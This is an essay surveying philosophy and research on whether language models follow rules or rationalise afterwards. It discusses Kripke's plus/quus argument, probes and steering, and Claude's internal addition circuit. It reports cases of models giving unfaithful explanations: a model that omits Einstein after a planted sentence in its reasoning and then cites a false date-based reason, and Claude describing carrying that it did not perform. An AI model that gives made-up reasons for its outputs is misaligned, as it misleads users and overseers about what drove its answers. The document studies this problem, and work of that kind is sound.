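# Whether large language models follow rules or only rationalise their answers

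## Following a rule, matching a rule and explaining oneself afterwards

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. It can answer questions, add numbers, keep to word limits and apply policies, and it can give reasons if asked. The stated reason is often a rule, such as a selection criterion for leaving something out or a policy that requires a refusal. Researchers want to know when the rule produced the answer, and when the model reached the answer some other way and added the rule afterwards as a justification. Philosophers and psychologists faced much the same problem with people decades earlier, and a good part of the vocabulary comes from them.

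Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models to list the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. The models normally included Albert Einstein more than 99% of the time. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the notes that each model writes before answering, saying that the model must avoid Einstein because he is a human and the model hates humans. When the models left Einstein out, the researchers asked why. One common answer was that the list prioritised scientists whose contributions fell primarily in the twentieth century. That rule did not cause the omission, and it would not have excluded Einstein, who published his best-known work in 1905 and 1915.

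The stated reason would be true only if the model had applied a test about dates while composing the list and left Einstein out because he failed it. In that case, removing the test should put him back on the list. The explanation is a claim about what caused the answer, so how sensible it sounds has no bearing on whether it is true.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by one

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) imagined two schools in Denmark, one teaching boys English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin and the other from a streamlined modern one. The two grammars count the same infinite set of sentences as well-formed, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, but each guides only half of them. Both also fit the behaviour of native English speakers but guide none of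 them, apart from some remnants of what they learned at school.

For Quine, behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it truly, as the law of falling bodies describes a falling stone. A rule guides a person's behaviour only if it helps cause that behaviour and the person knows the rule and can state it. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers wanted something in between, rules that native speakers have in mind but can't put into words. Quine distrusted this idea because he didn't see what observation could show that a speaker tacitly uses one of two grammars that pick out the same sentences. He thought asking the speaker wouldn't help, because nobody had yet said what it means for one of two equivalent grammars to be the real one, and the speaker can't answer a question that the linguist doesn't understand either. Chomsky is generally thought to have dealt with the objection, though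 King argues in *Quine and Chomsky* that he did not.

Research on language models needs the in-between notion. In this sense, a rule guides a model if the model behaves as the rule prescribes because it represents the rule internally and uses it to produce the behaviour. The model need not be able to state the rule. Quine's worry applies fully to models, but researchers can inspect and change a model's internal parts, which linguists can't do with a speaker.

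Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, replies to Quine using the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge. Suppose two toy networks complete sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". One has memorised every sentence separately, while the other processes all sentences about the Eiffel Tower through a single shared component. Their outputs may be identical, but altering the shared component changes every Eiffel Tower answer at once, whereas altering one memorised pair changes only one answer. This reply seems decent as far as it goes, but it depends on finding the component. It also doesn't address the more radical argument of Saul Kripke, who asked whether any fact at all could settle which rule somebody follows.

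The problem also arises in ordinary experiments. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) uses a task in which people learn from examples what makes an object "wudsy", such as being blue or small but not both. Language models matched the human data at least as well as the best earlier models, which combine explicit logical operators, but the two kinds of model make different predictions about which rules people infer.

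### Using a rule and explaining truthfully

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A model may use a rule or not, and its explanation may be faithful or not, so there are four combinations. Suppose that a shop takes returns within 30 days, and that a model handling its messages refuses a refund on a purchase made 45 days ago:

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
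|---|---|---|
| **Rule used** | The model compares the date with the 30-day limit and cites the limit. | The model compares the date with the 30-day limit and blames the torn packaging. |
| **Rule not used** | The model refuses because the message resembles others that met with refusals in its training text, and reports that it went by resemblance. | The model refuses because of that resemblance and cites the 30-day limit. |

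If a model decides by resemblance and then cites the limit, its explanation is a post-hoc rationalisation, meaning a justification for an answer that something else determined. A model that had checked the date would give the customer exactly the same explanation, so no one can tell from the transcript which of the two happened.

The Einstein lists are the same kind of case as the torn packaging. The inserted sentence worked as a rule ("leave Einstein out"), and the model followed it but then named a different rule. How often this happened varied a lot. Hao and colleagues ran 50 such list questions, each with an item that nearly always appears in the answer. With the hateful sentence inserted, the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, listed the expected item in only 7.8% of runs and acknowledged the real reason in 1.0% of follow-ups. With a milder reason inserted (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted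 Einstein's name), the larger Qwen3-235B acknowledged it 71% of the time.

### What happens inside a model

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the numbers, partly by using information from earlier tokens. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token, so after "The Eiffel Tower is in" the token "Paris" should have a high probability. The program picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

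Training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes, until its predictions improve. Nobody writes rules into the weights, so any rule they contain got there because it helped with prediction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how recognisable concepts emerge this way as directions in the activations, meaning patterns of numbers that can be more or less strongly present. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, one such direction became strongly active whenever the Golden Gate Bridge came up, in any of several languages and even in pictures.

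After this, developers usually apply instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with suitable responses. Many also train on human judgements of which of two responses is better. Training on these judgements might reward explanations that readers like, whether or not they are true of the model.

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Each new token becomes part of the input, so the chain can carry intermediate results forward, and it clearly helps. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that a reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, and that scientists still disagree about what these models are doing when they write such chains.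 A chain can be useful without faithfully showing how the model reached its answer, because the model's activations may already settle the answer before the chain begins.

Explanations given after an answer have a further weakness, because the model is continuing text that already contains the answer. In an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers used random sampling to pick a choice for the model and put it into the conversation. The model's explanations then matched whichever choice was picked. When the researchers supplied a reason along with the choice beforehand, the model reported that reason. So models can report an existing reason, but will also produce one when none exists.

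### Four ways to test

The easiest test is to ask more questions. Budding gives the example of a network that sorts cats from dogs. It might use the ears or the pupils, which give the same answer on ordinary photographs, and testing it on a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils would show which. With language models, researchers reword a problem or extend it beyond the range that training covered (an out-of-distribution test). *Absurd World* (2026) gives models small, fully specified rules that contradict normal expectations, and finds failures caused specifically by the contradiction. This suggests that the models use a heuristic, a shortcut that gives right answers over some range of inputs without carrying out the general procedure. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), a model with the correct procedure in its prompt still failed as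 the number sequences got longer.

Passing such tests is compatible with any rule that gives the same answers on the cases tested. Failing them is also weaker evidence against rule-following than it seems, because people who know how to do long multiplication still drop digits when the numbers get long. The pattern of errors therefore probably matters more than the number of errors.

Researchers can also test a stated reason by changing the case so that it no longer holds. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked models which of several films had the director who died later. One model rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date, the model switched to that film, but an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its choice, so the stated reason did affect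 the answer in this case. Overall, the results were mixed. Across three models choosing among four options, adding the missing fact shifted choices more than adding an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57), but three other models showed no clear effect, and neither did the original three with six options. In about a third of the specific rejections, the profile already contained what the model said was missing.

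Editing the chain of thought tests more directly whether it matters. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models questions with two possible answers, took the runs that ended correctly, and replaced the chain with an ellipsis. In 18 of 20 pairings of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed, so the models mostly didn't need the text. They then replaced the chain with one containing a mistake. On a task about spotting anachronisms, this changed more than half of each model's answers, even though chains of thought helped accuracy least on that task. So an edit that changes the answer shows that the text can influence it, but not that the original text did.

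Cutting text from a model's reasoning can also change its decisions for reasons unrelated to the content removed. In *Why2Speak* (2026), truncating the reasoning changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler changed even more. Some of the apparent dependence on reasoning was therefore a reaction to the strange format of the altered text. After accounting for this, the content had a modest effect.

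Researchers can instead look inside the model with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations. Cox and colleagues recorded activations at the last token before the chain of thought and averaged them separately over runs that ended in "yes" (μ_yes) and runs that ended in "no" (μ_no). The probe scores a new run by how closely its activations point along the direction w = μ_yes − μ_no. The usual measure of such a probe is the probability that it ranks a random "yes" run above a random "no" run, which is 0.5 for guessing. On three of the four tasks, this probability was mostly above 0.9 before the model had written any reasoning. On logical deduction, where the chain of thought helped most, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

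A probe's success shows only correlation, because the model may not use the information the probe finds. A probe can even do well by memorising which words go with which label, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts how researchers introduced control tasks with random labels to catch this. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) measured the difference between what a truthfulness probe reads and what the model uses. Switching off internal features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

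Researchers can test for causes by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations and observing what the model does. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge direction, the model named the bridge as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. Cox and colleagues added multiples of w while the model wrote its chain of thought, and answers flipped more often than with random vectors of the same size at right angles to w. They needed this comparison because adding any large enough vector breaks a model, and if the model then guesses between two options, it will flip half its answers. In one steered run, the model wrote in its chain of thought that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer the researchers were steering it towards.

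A null result from steering can mean that the tool doesn't work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) drew no conclusion either way after a preliminary check changed none of 400 answers. A positive result shows that a direction can change the answer, but not that the model normally relies on it. Because a direction for "yes" represents an answer rather than a rule, evidence for a rule would need to look more like the pattern in Budding's toy network, where changing one component changes all the cases the rule covers in the way the altered rule predicts.

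### How well people do

It would be unfair to hold models to a standard of self-explanation that people don't meet. In what looked like a consumer survey in a shop, Nisbett and Wilson (1977, *Telling More Than We Can Know*) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everybody denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" became more likely to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the word pairs, but they explained their answers with remarks like "My mother uses Tide".

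Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe the process behind such choices but consult a theory of what would plausibly cause them. On this account, people are right when the real cause happens to be both noticeable and plausible. The case is somewhat weaker because the researchers picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they admitted that they too were bad at predicting the effects. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also objects that the cause of a decision is different from the process of deciding. On that view, the shoppers' ignorance of what caused their choices wasn't a failure of introspection.

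Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to catch individuals explaining choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at once, and no more than 26% by any measure. Their reasons for the swapped face were as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for faces they had chosen. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, while others gave reasons that fit their original choice, such as praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face.

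Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated this with 50 people comparing AI responses, the same kind of judgement that developers use in training. The participants missed 91% of the swaps. Wu also told language models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Most of the fifteen models objected nearly every time while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the reasoning was removed and only the choice remained, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%.

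None of this shows that the people had no rule. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that the shoppers had a habit of holding off on the first garments they saw in favour of later ones. If that is right, something a lot like a rule guided their choices, and none of them mentioned it when explaining those choices. If Chomsky is right about grammar, native speakers also follow a rule they fail to state when they make up a bad reason for why a sentence sounds wrong. Likewise, a model that gives a false explanation may have been guessing, or it may have applied a rule fairly reliably and named another one. Finding out which requires tests of its behaviour or its internals. True statements of a rule call for the same caution, since a model can pick up the textbook wording from its training text and still get its answers some other way.

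## Whether anything inside a model could settle which rule it follows

Quine doubted that observation could show which of two equivalent grammars a speaker tacitly uses. Saul Kripke went further in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), arguing that even an observer who could see everything, including the inside of the speaker's head, would find no fact that makes it true that the speaker means addition by "plus". If Kripke is right, looking inside a language model couldn't reveal which rule it follows either, because no fact there would settle the question.

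Kripke took the problem from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), sections 185 to 242. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to write the series "+2" and gets it right up to 1,000. The pupil then writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008 and believes this continues the series in the same way. Pointing to the earlier numbers doesn't help the teacher, because they also fit the rule "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that".

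Number puzzles have the same weakness. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (Ghojogh and Ghojogh, 2026) continues the series 2, 4, 8 in three ways. Doubling gives 16, adding 2 and 4 alternately gives 10, and a cubic polynomial gives 7,004. Any number can come next, because (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) is zero for the first three terms and 6 for the fourth. Adding a multiple of it to 2ⁿ therefore preserves 2, 4, 8 and changes the 16 to any chosen number.

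### 68 plus 57

Suppose that Jones has never added numbers as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, because everyone has done only finitely many sums.) Jones now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that he should have said 5, because he has always used "+" for a different function, which Kripke calls quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the definition:

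x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum Jones has ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 make 125 but disputes that Jones meant addition by "+", so checking the arithmetic doesn't help. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) explains that the sceptic also grants Jones a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about his own mind and behaviour. Most philosophers therefore read the argument as being about what facts exist rather than what anyone can know.

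Kripke thought the quus story was obviously false. If so, some fact must make it false, but he considered about ten candidates and found none that worked. The fact would have to pick out addition for every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has considered. It would also have to show why Jones is justified in answering 125, not just predict that he will.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the argument to language models by treating the training data as the finite record. The sums a model has seen fit addition, but they also fit endless rules that differ from addition on other sums. Testing the model on new sums only makes the record longer. If it gets everything right up to 40 digits, its answers still fit a quus-like rule that departs from addition at 41.

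### Dispositions

An obvious reply is that Jones would have said 125 if anyone had asked him earlier. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and perhaps meaning addition is likewise a disposition to give sums.

Kripke objected that dispositions are finite too. Jones will die, and some numbers are too long for him to take in. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it agrees with addition for every pair Jones could handle and gives 5 for all others, so that Jones's dispositions fit both functions. Kripke rejected the reply that Jones would still give the sum if he had a larger brain and a longer life, because nobody knows what such a creature would do, and it might go insane. Stipulating that the enlarged Jones carries out his intention to add assumes that he meant addition, which is the point in dispute.

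Dispositions also include errors. If Jones reliably answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7, most people would say that he is adding badly. But if he means whatever function fits his answers, he has made no mistake and is computing a different function correctly. Kripke thought that almost all the objections came down to one fault, that a disposition determines what Jones will say rather than what he ought to say.

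Philosophers have tried to repair the view. *Rule-Following II* (Reiland 2024) describes a version by Jared Warren that counts only responses that survive rechecking under normal conditions, and that builds complex dispositions out of simple ones. Jones might then count as disposed to add enormous numbers because he can add one column and move on to the next. I think most readers would grant that this deals with finitude fairly well, but it is less clear that it deals with error. Andrea Guardo asks why the dispositions without mistakes should determine what Jones means, rather than the larger set that includes the mistakes.

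A model's dispositions are in some ways easier to pin down than a person's, because its weights stay fixed after training. But these dispositions are still finite, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Barman and colleagues reply to the suggestion that training gives a model something like a disposition covering new cases by arguing that nothing guarantees that cases outside the training range will follow the same pattern.

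A purely dispositional account has more trouble with error. If a model reliably drops a carry in long sums, the account implies that it is flawlessly following a strange rule. The blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* points out that a model always follows one very complicated rule, the whole computation that its weights define. It appears to follow the rule for addition on inputs where the complicated rule reduces to that simpler one. To call the dropped carry a mistake, we have to bring in addition as a standard from outside the model.

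### An algorithm in the head or in the network

The sceptic can challenge the suggestion that Jones's procedure settles which rule he follows. Jones could count out 68 marbles and 57 marbles, push the heaps together and count the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" Jones has always meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it, unless it came from joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. If Jones explains what he means by "count", the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that explanation, and of any further explanation Jones gives. This is the regress behind section 201 of the *Investigations*, where Wittgenstein observes that any course of action can agree with a rule on some interpretation of it.

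The regress also applies to a chain of thought. A model that writes "8 plus 7 is 15, write 5, carry 1" has stated part of a procedure, but it still has to apply what it wrote. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* compares correcting a reasoning model's errors to Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise, in which the Tortoise accepts an argument's premises, and each added statement that the conclusion follows from them, but still refuses to draw the conclusion.

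Kripke had a separate argument about circuits, which seem to escape this problem because they run without having to read their instructions. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs it from a 1984 lecture. Every physical machine has limited storage and eventually breaks down. Let N be a number with more digits than any machine will ever be able to handle, and let "nultiplication" give the product for numbers below N and zero otherwise. No calculator will ever produce an answer that distinguishes multiplying from nultiplying. Saying that it would give the true product if it never malfunctioned doesn't settle the matter, because whether it is malfunctioning depends on which program it is meant to be running. Jeff Buechner (2011), who drew on the same lecture, treats the argument as a corollary of the case against dispositions.

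The designers' intentions settle which rule an ordinary calculator follows. They wouldn't settle it for a calculator that fell from the sky, and Burgess argues that they can't for a brain. A language model is somewhere in between. Engineers wrote the code that runs the network and can say when that code goes wrong, but nobody wrote the routine the network uses to add. Its developers presumably wanted correct sums, but that sets a standard for the answers and leaves open how the network reaches them. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* mentions small networks of similar design that learned different algorithms for addition on a clock face.

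Much of the mechanism reply still holds, at least for the original quus. A network that computed quus would need some part that responds to whether a number has reached 57, and researchers could look for that part and disable it. If they found that one component handles carrying in every column, whatever the size of the numbers, they would have good evidence against quus. This is the argument about shared components that Budding took from Martin Davies. It doesn't work against rival rules that differ from addition only on inputs the network can't process. Nothing in the mechanism counts against those rules, because they make no difference to anything the network does.

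There is another reason to think the mechanism reply works better for models than for Jones. Reiland argues that Kripke's demand for justification applies to meaningful speech, which people produce intentionally and which a rule has to guide from their own point of view, but not to representations that a mind uses without choosing to. Research on activations concerns representations of the unchosen kind, so the demand for justification, Kripke's favourite objection, doesn't apply to it, although the objections about finitude and error still do. But this also means that finding a rule at work inside a network would not show that the network has a reason for its answer in the way that Jones does.

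### Simplicity

Kripke argued that we can't conclude that Jones means addition just because addition is simpler than quus. Simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses when they don't know all the facts, but the sceptic supposes that all the facts are known and that none of them favours addition.

The philosopher David Lewis gave simplicity a stronger role. He held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they fit the objective structure of the world better. On his view, a thought is about tables partly because that is the most natural interpretation consistent with the evidence, so naturalness helps make it a thought about tables and isn't just a sign that it is one. Reiland agrees with critics that this can't explain how a speaker follows a rule, since nobody consults the structure of the world before speaking, but thinks it might still explain the contents of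 thought.

In a network, the nearest equivalent is an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to extend the training data in one way rather than another. It has the advantage of being a causal fact about the system. Barman and colleagues found that marking which column each digit belongs to let a small model add longer numbers, though it failed more often as the numbers grew. But what is simple for a network may not be simple for people. A network might learn a patchwork of shortcuts more easily than carrying, and its bias would then favour the patchwork. An inductive bias can explain why a network continues as it does, but it doesn't make the continuation correct.

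### Correction by a community

Kripke's solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, is to accept that no fact about Jones makes him mean addition, and to describe instead when people are entitled to say that he does. They are entitled to say so if his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, and they stop saying so if he starts giving bizarre answers. The practice is useful because people rely on one another's answers. For example, a customer who hands a grocer a slip reading "five red apples" needs the grocer to count the way other people do.

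A person considered in isolation lacks this check. If Robinson Crusoe had been alone since birth and felt sure that "green" applied to some blue object, nobody could correct him. Whatever seemed right to him would be right, and Wittgenstein concluded in section 258 that in such a case it makes no sense to talk about "right".

Critics soon noticed that a community faces much the same trouble. Simon Blackburn pointed out that its members' dispositions are finite too, so all their answers still fit a bent rule that differs from addition for numbers beyond their reach. Whatever seems right to the whole community would also be right, with nobody left to correct it. Wright (1984) likewise judged that the community does no better than the solitary speaker where objective meaning is concerned. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker objected that a practice requires regular repetition but not several people,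 so Crusoe could have one. I find it hard to see how adding people would supply a fact that was missing from each of them, and Kripke did not claim that it would, since his solution describes how people use the word "correct".

*Machines of Meaning* (2024) goes further and holds that rules are models of consistencies in behaviour, not the source of that behaviour. Taken literally, this means that rules can fit behaviour but never guide it. That can't be quite right as a general claim, since Quine's Danish schoolboys built some of their English sentences by consulting the rules they had learned.

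Several authors conclude that language models don't follow rules because they don't belong to the kind of practice that rule-following requires. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, since a rule-follower must belong to a practice in which others can evaluate it, correct it and ask it to justify itself. Fenoglio says that no behavioural test could show that a model belongs to such a practice, and that greater capability would make no difference. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could admit artificial systems to one.

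On this view, following a rule is a status, rather like citizenship. The position is consistent, but it has no bearing on how a model gets to 125. A network with a general adding circuit would have the same status as one with a memorised table.

Natarajan's *Does Content Effect in LLMs Point to Genuine Reasoning?* applies three conditions for rule-following from the philosopher Diane Proudfoot. A rule-follower must act in a social environment, have a history of training by examples, reward or punishment, and attach normative weight to its behaviour, meaning that it gives an answer because the answer is correct. Natarajan thinks that models meet the social condition, if only thinly, because people prompt them and respond to them, and that they also meet the training condition. Natarajan argues that they do not meet the third, using a thought experiment about a model trained on medieval texts.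 Galileo shows the model evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun, but it keeps to the view in those texts. If he edits that one belief, the beliefs that depend on it do not change.

This only weakly supports Natarajan's conclusion that models cannot attach normative weight even in principle. The thought experiment assumes how the model would respond, and many medieval scholars raised on the same books would also have resisted Galileo. The claim about editing beliefs rests on experiments, but these show only how particular models and editing methods behaved.

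Whether models receive correction at all matters more than the medieval model. Barman and colleagues contrast a speaker held to a rule by an ongoing practice with a model under test, which faces only a "frozen record" of past judgements. That is true of a benchmark but not of a model's whole history, because developers correct models during training, as Natarajan notes. It remains open whether such correction commits a model to anything.

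### Standing by a reason

According to the philosopher Robert Brandom, to assert something is to commit oneself to it and let other people keep score. They can work out what follows from the claim and point out when it conflicts with something else the speaker has said. A speaker who can't resolve the conflict loses entitlement to the claim, roughly the right to keep asserting it, and has to withdraw or repair it. A reason is a further claim that can give a speaker this entitlement or help restore it.

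In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad used the account to examine a November 2025 conversation with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Muhammad asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude answered that governments should regulate them instead, partly because adults should be free to choose their relationships and partly because AI companions can bring "genuine comfort" to isolated people.

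Muhammad then challenged each of these reasons. When a second prompt introduced phrases such as "manipulative targeting", Claude called for stronger regulation and compared AI companions to social media and dating apps, but it did not reconsider whether manipulated users choose freely. A third prompt described hypothetical long-term studies that found more social withdrawal and worse mental health among users. Claude acknowledged the conflict and said that a ban would become easier to defend, but it kept using phrases like "if the data showed" and never withdrew the claim about comfort. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how a reasonable speaker would revise a view without revising one.

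The verdict seems too strong for evidence from one conversation with no human comparison. The studies were imaginary, so a conditional answer was arguably right. The verdict also depends heavily on wording. Developers could probably train a model to say "my earlier claim was false" whenever someone produces contrary evidence, but it is doubtful that this alone would turn its explanations into reasons.

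Muhammad anticipates the objection that people hedge in the same way, and replies that others can later hold people to what they said, whereas Claude is not bound by its earlier answers and readers supply most of the continuity between them. This is a better argument than the one from the transcript, but it is also about Claude's status, so it would apply equally to a conversation in which Claude had revised its view perfectly.

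Being committed to a reason is also different from having acted on it. Suppose a shop assistant refuses a refund out of irritation and cites the 30-day limit. The assistant is now committed to the limit, and the next customer can appeal to it, but the explanation is still unfaithful because irritation caused the refusal. Conversely, a model's explanation could fail Brandom's standard and still accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

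### What experiments can settle

Kripke's argument applies to people as much as to models. A person has a finite past, finite dispositions and a brain that makes mistakes, and the argument doesn't depend on what the person is made of. It therefore can't show by itself that people follow rules and models don't. Anyone who wants that conclusion has to add a premise about something people have and models lack, such as membership of a practice, and defend it separately.

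The argument also doesn't predict that models will fail, although Barman and colleagues say that accuracy collapses on longer numbers "as the plus/quus problem predicts". A model that added perfectly at every length anyone tried would face the sceptic just as Jones does. The collapse is evidence about what those models learned, but that evidence doesn't depend on Kripke's argument.

The question of what makes 125 the correct answer to 68 + 57, when someone could have used "+" to mean quus, has become confused with the question of what process produces the 125. Barman and colleagues themselves note that a shared practice fixes which continuation counts as correct but does not reveal what capacity produces it.

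No experiment on a model can determine what counts as a correct answer. Researchers have to decide that before they can score anything, and for arithmetic they follow the way people already use "+". They can then investigate how the model produces its answers. Tests of behaviour and of internal components can each rule out particular alternatives to addition, but never all of them.

*Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* similarly distinguishes a philosophical guarantee from an operational one, the kind schools want from pupils and engineers want from chips. It also explains why a test score is a poor guarantee. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly but got only 69.2% of answers right when multiplying six-digit numbers by eight-digit ones. A nine-year-old who could do the four-digit problems would pass without being set the longer ones. Teachers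 check the child's working to see whether the method is right, and forgive a few slips. The post suggests that the equivalent for a model would be an analysis of its internal workings, since its written working is only more output.

When a rule is written in ordinary language, it can be unclear whether a model has applied it correctly. Suppose a customer posts a parcel on day 29, it reaches the shop on day 32, and the model refuses the refund. Researchers might discover by examining the model that it compared the arrival date with the 30-day limit. Whether it should have used the posting date depends on what the shop and its customers understand by a return, and somebody would have to ask them to find out.

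## How models add numbers and how they say they do it

Addition is a convenient test case because the answers are undisputed and most people learned the same procedure. To add 36 and 59, they add the units, carry the 1, then add the tens to get 95. Researchers can look for this procedure inside a model and also ask the model what it did.

### 36 plus 59 inside Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. A network's neurons (the individual numbers that its layers compute) each tend to respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate Haiku using 30 million features, many of which are active for one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They then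 drew a graph of which active features strengthened which others as Haiku produced the answer. To find out what each of these features responds to, they gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated the feature.

The graph shows two parallel paths. The first estimates the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which in turn strengthens a feature for sums near 92. The second path calculates only the last digit, but does so exactly. A feature for adding a number ending in 9 feeds into one that is active when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, which in turn strengthens a feature for sums ending in 5. The last layers combine the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate can be fairly poor, since any estimate between 90 and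 100 would give the same answer.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and many people also know their one-digit sums by heart. But no step in the graph carries a 1. The approximate path estimates the whole sum, so its estimate already includes whatever the units add to the tens.

The method could have missed a carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also say that they chose to present successes, and that even these show only a small fraction of what the model computes. They checked their main hypotheses by suppressing or swapping features in Claude itself, which is better evidence than the graph alone.

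### The method Claude described

The researchers also gave Claude the sum in a conversation and asked how it had got 95. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to get 9. The researchers traced how Claude had produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features, so Claude had not switched to carrying.

The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain by predicting explanations that people had written, which usually describe carrying for a sum like 36 + 59. It learned to add by predicting the answers to sums, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out that it had to develop its own strategies for this, without hints from the written explanations. Training never had to connect the two abilities. Later tokens can draw on activations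 from earlier ones, so a model might in principle report something about how it reached an answer, but predicting a textbook explanation doesn't require it to.

Claude's account is partly right. It does combine the 6 with the 9 and get a 5, but the carrying it describes doesn't match what it did. The question was also ambiguous, because someone who asks "how did you get that?" may only want a way to check the sum, and Claude's reply gives them a good one. But read literally, the reply is an unfaithful account of what produced the 95. Claude gave the explanation that most people would find plausible, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did for their choice of stockings. If Claude had first written out the columns and the carry, the same explanation could have been true of the written working.

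### The same feature in tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where the 6-and-9 feature was active and found it in passages with no plus sign, which a memorised answer to 36 + 59 would not explain. One such passage was a table of astronomical observations. The earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the current one had started at minute 6. The feature was active where the model had to predict that the current observation would end at minute 45.

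The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in citations to academic journals. In one patent text, the model had to predict the year after a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 features with features for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which is the right change because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

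The citation result has the same form as Budding's example of a network with a shared component. A lookup feature that Claude uses for plain sums also produces the last digit of the year in a citation, and altering the feature changes the year to match the new digits. The result also counts against a quus-like rule, because the feature is active for both small and large numbers. However, Lindsey and colleagues report altering the feature for only one citation, and for the astronomical table they show only that it was active. They also leave open how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

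Claude can also use a sum without writing it out. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it correctly continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but when other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the features for 4 + 5 also contribute to the steps that lead to 27.

### Heuristics, circles and digits

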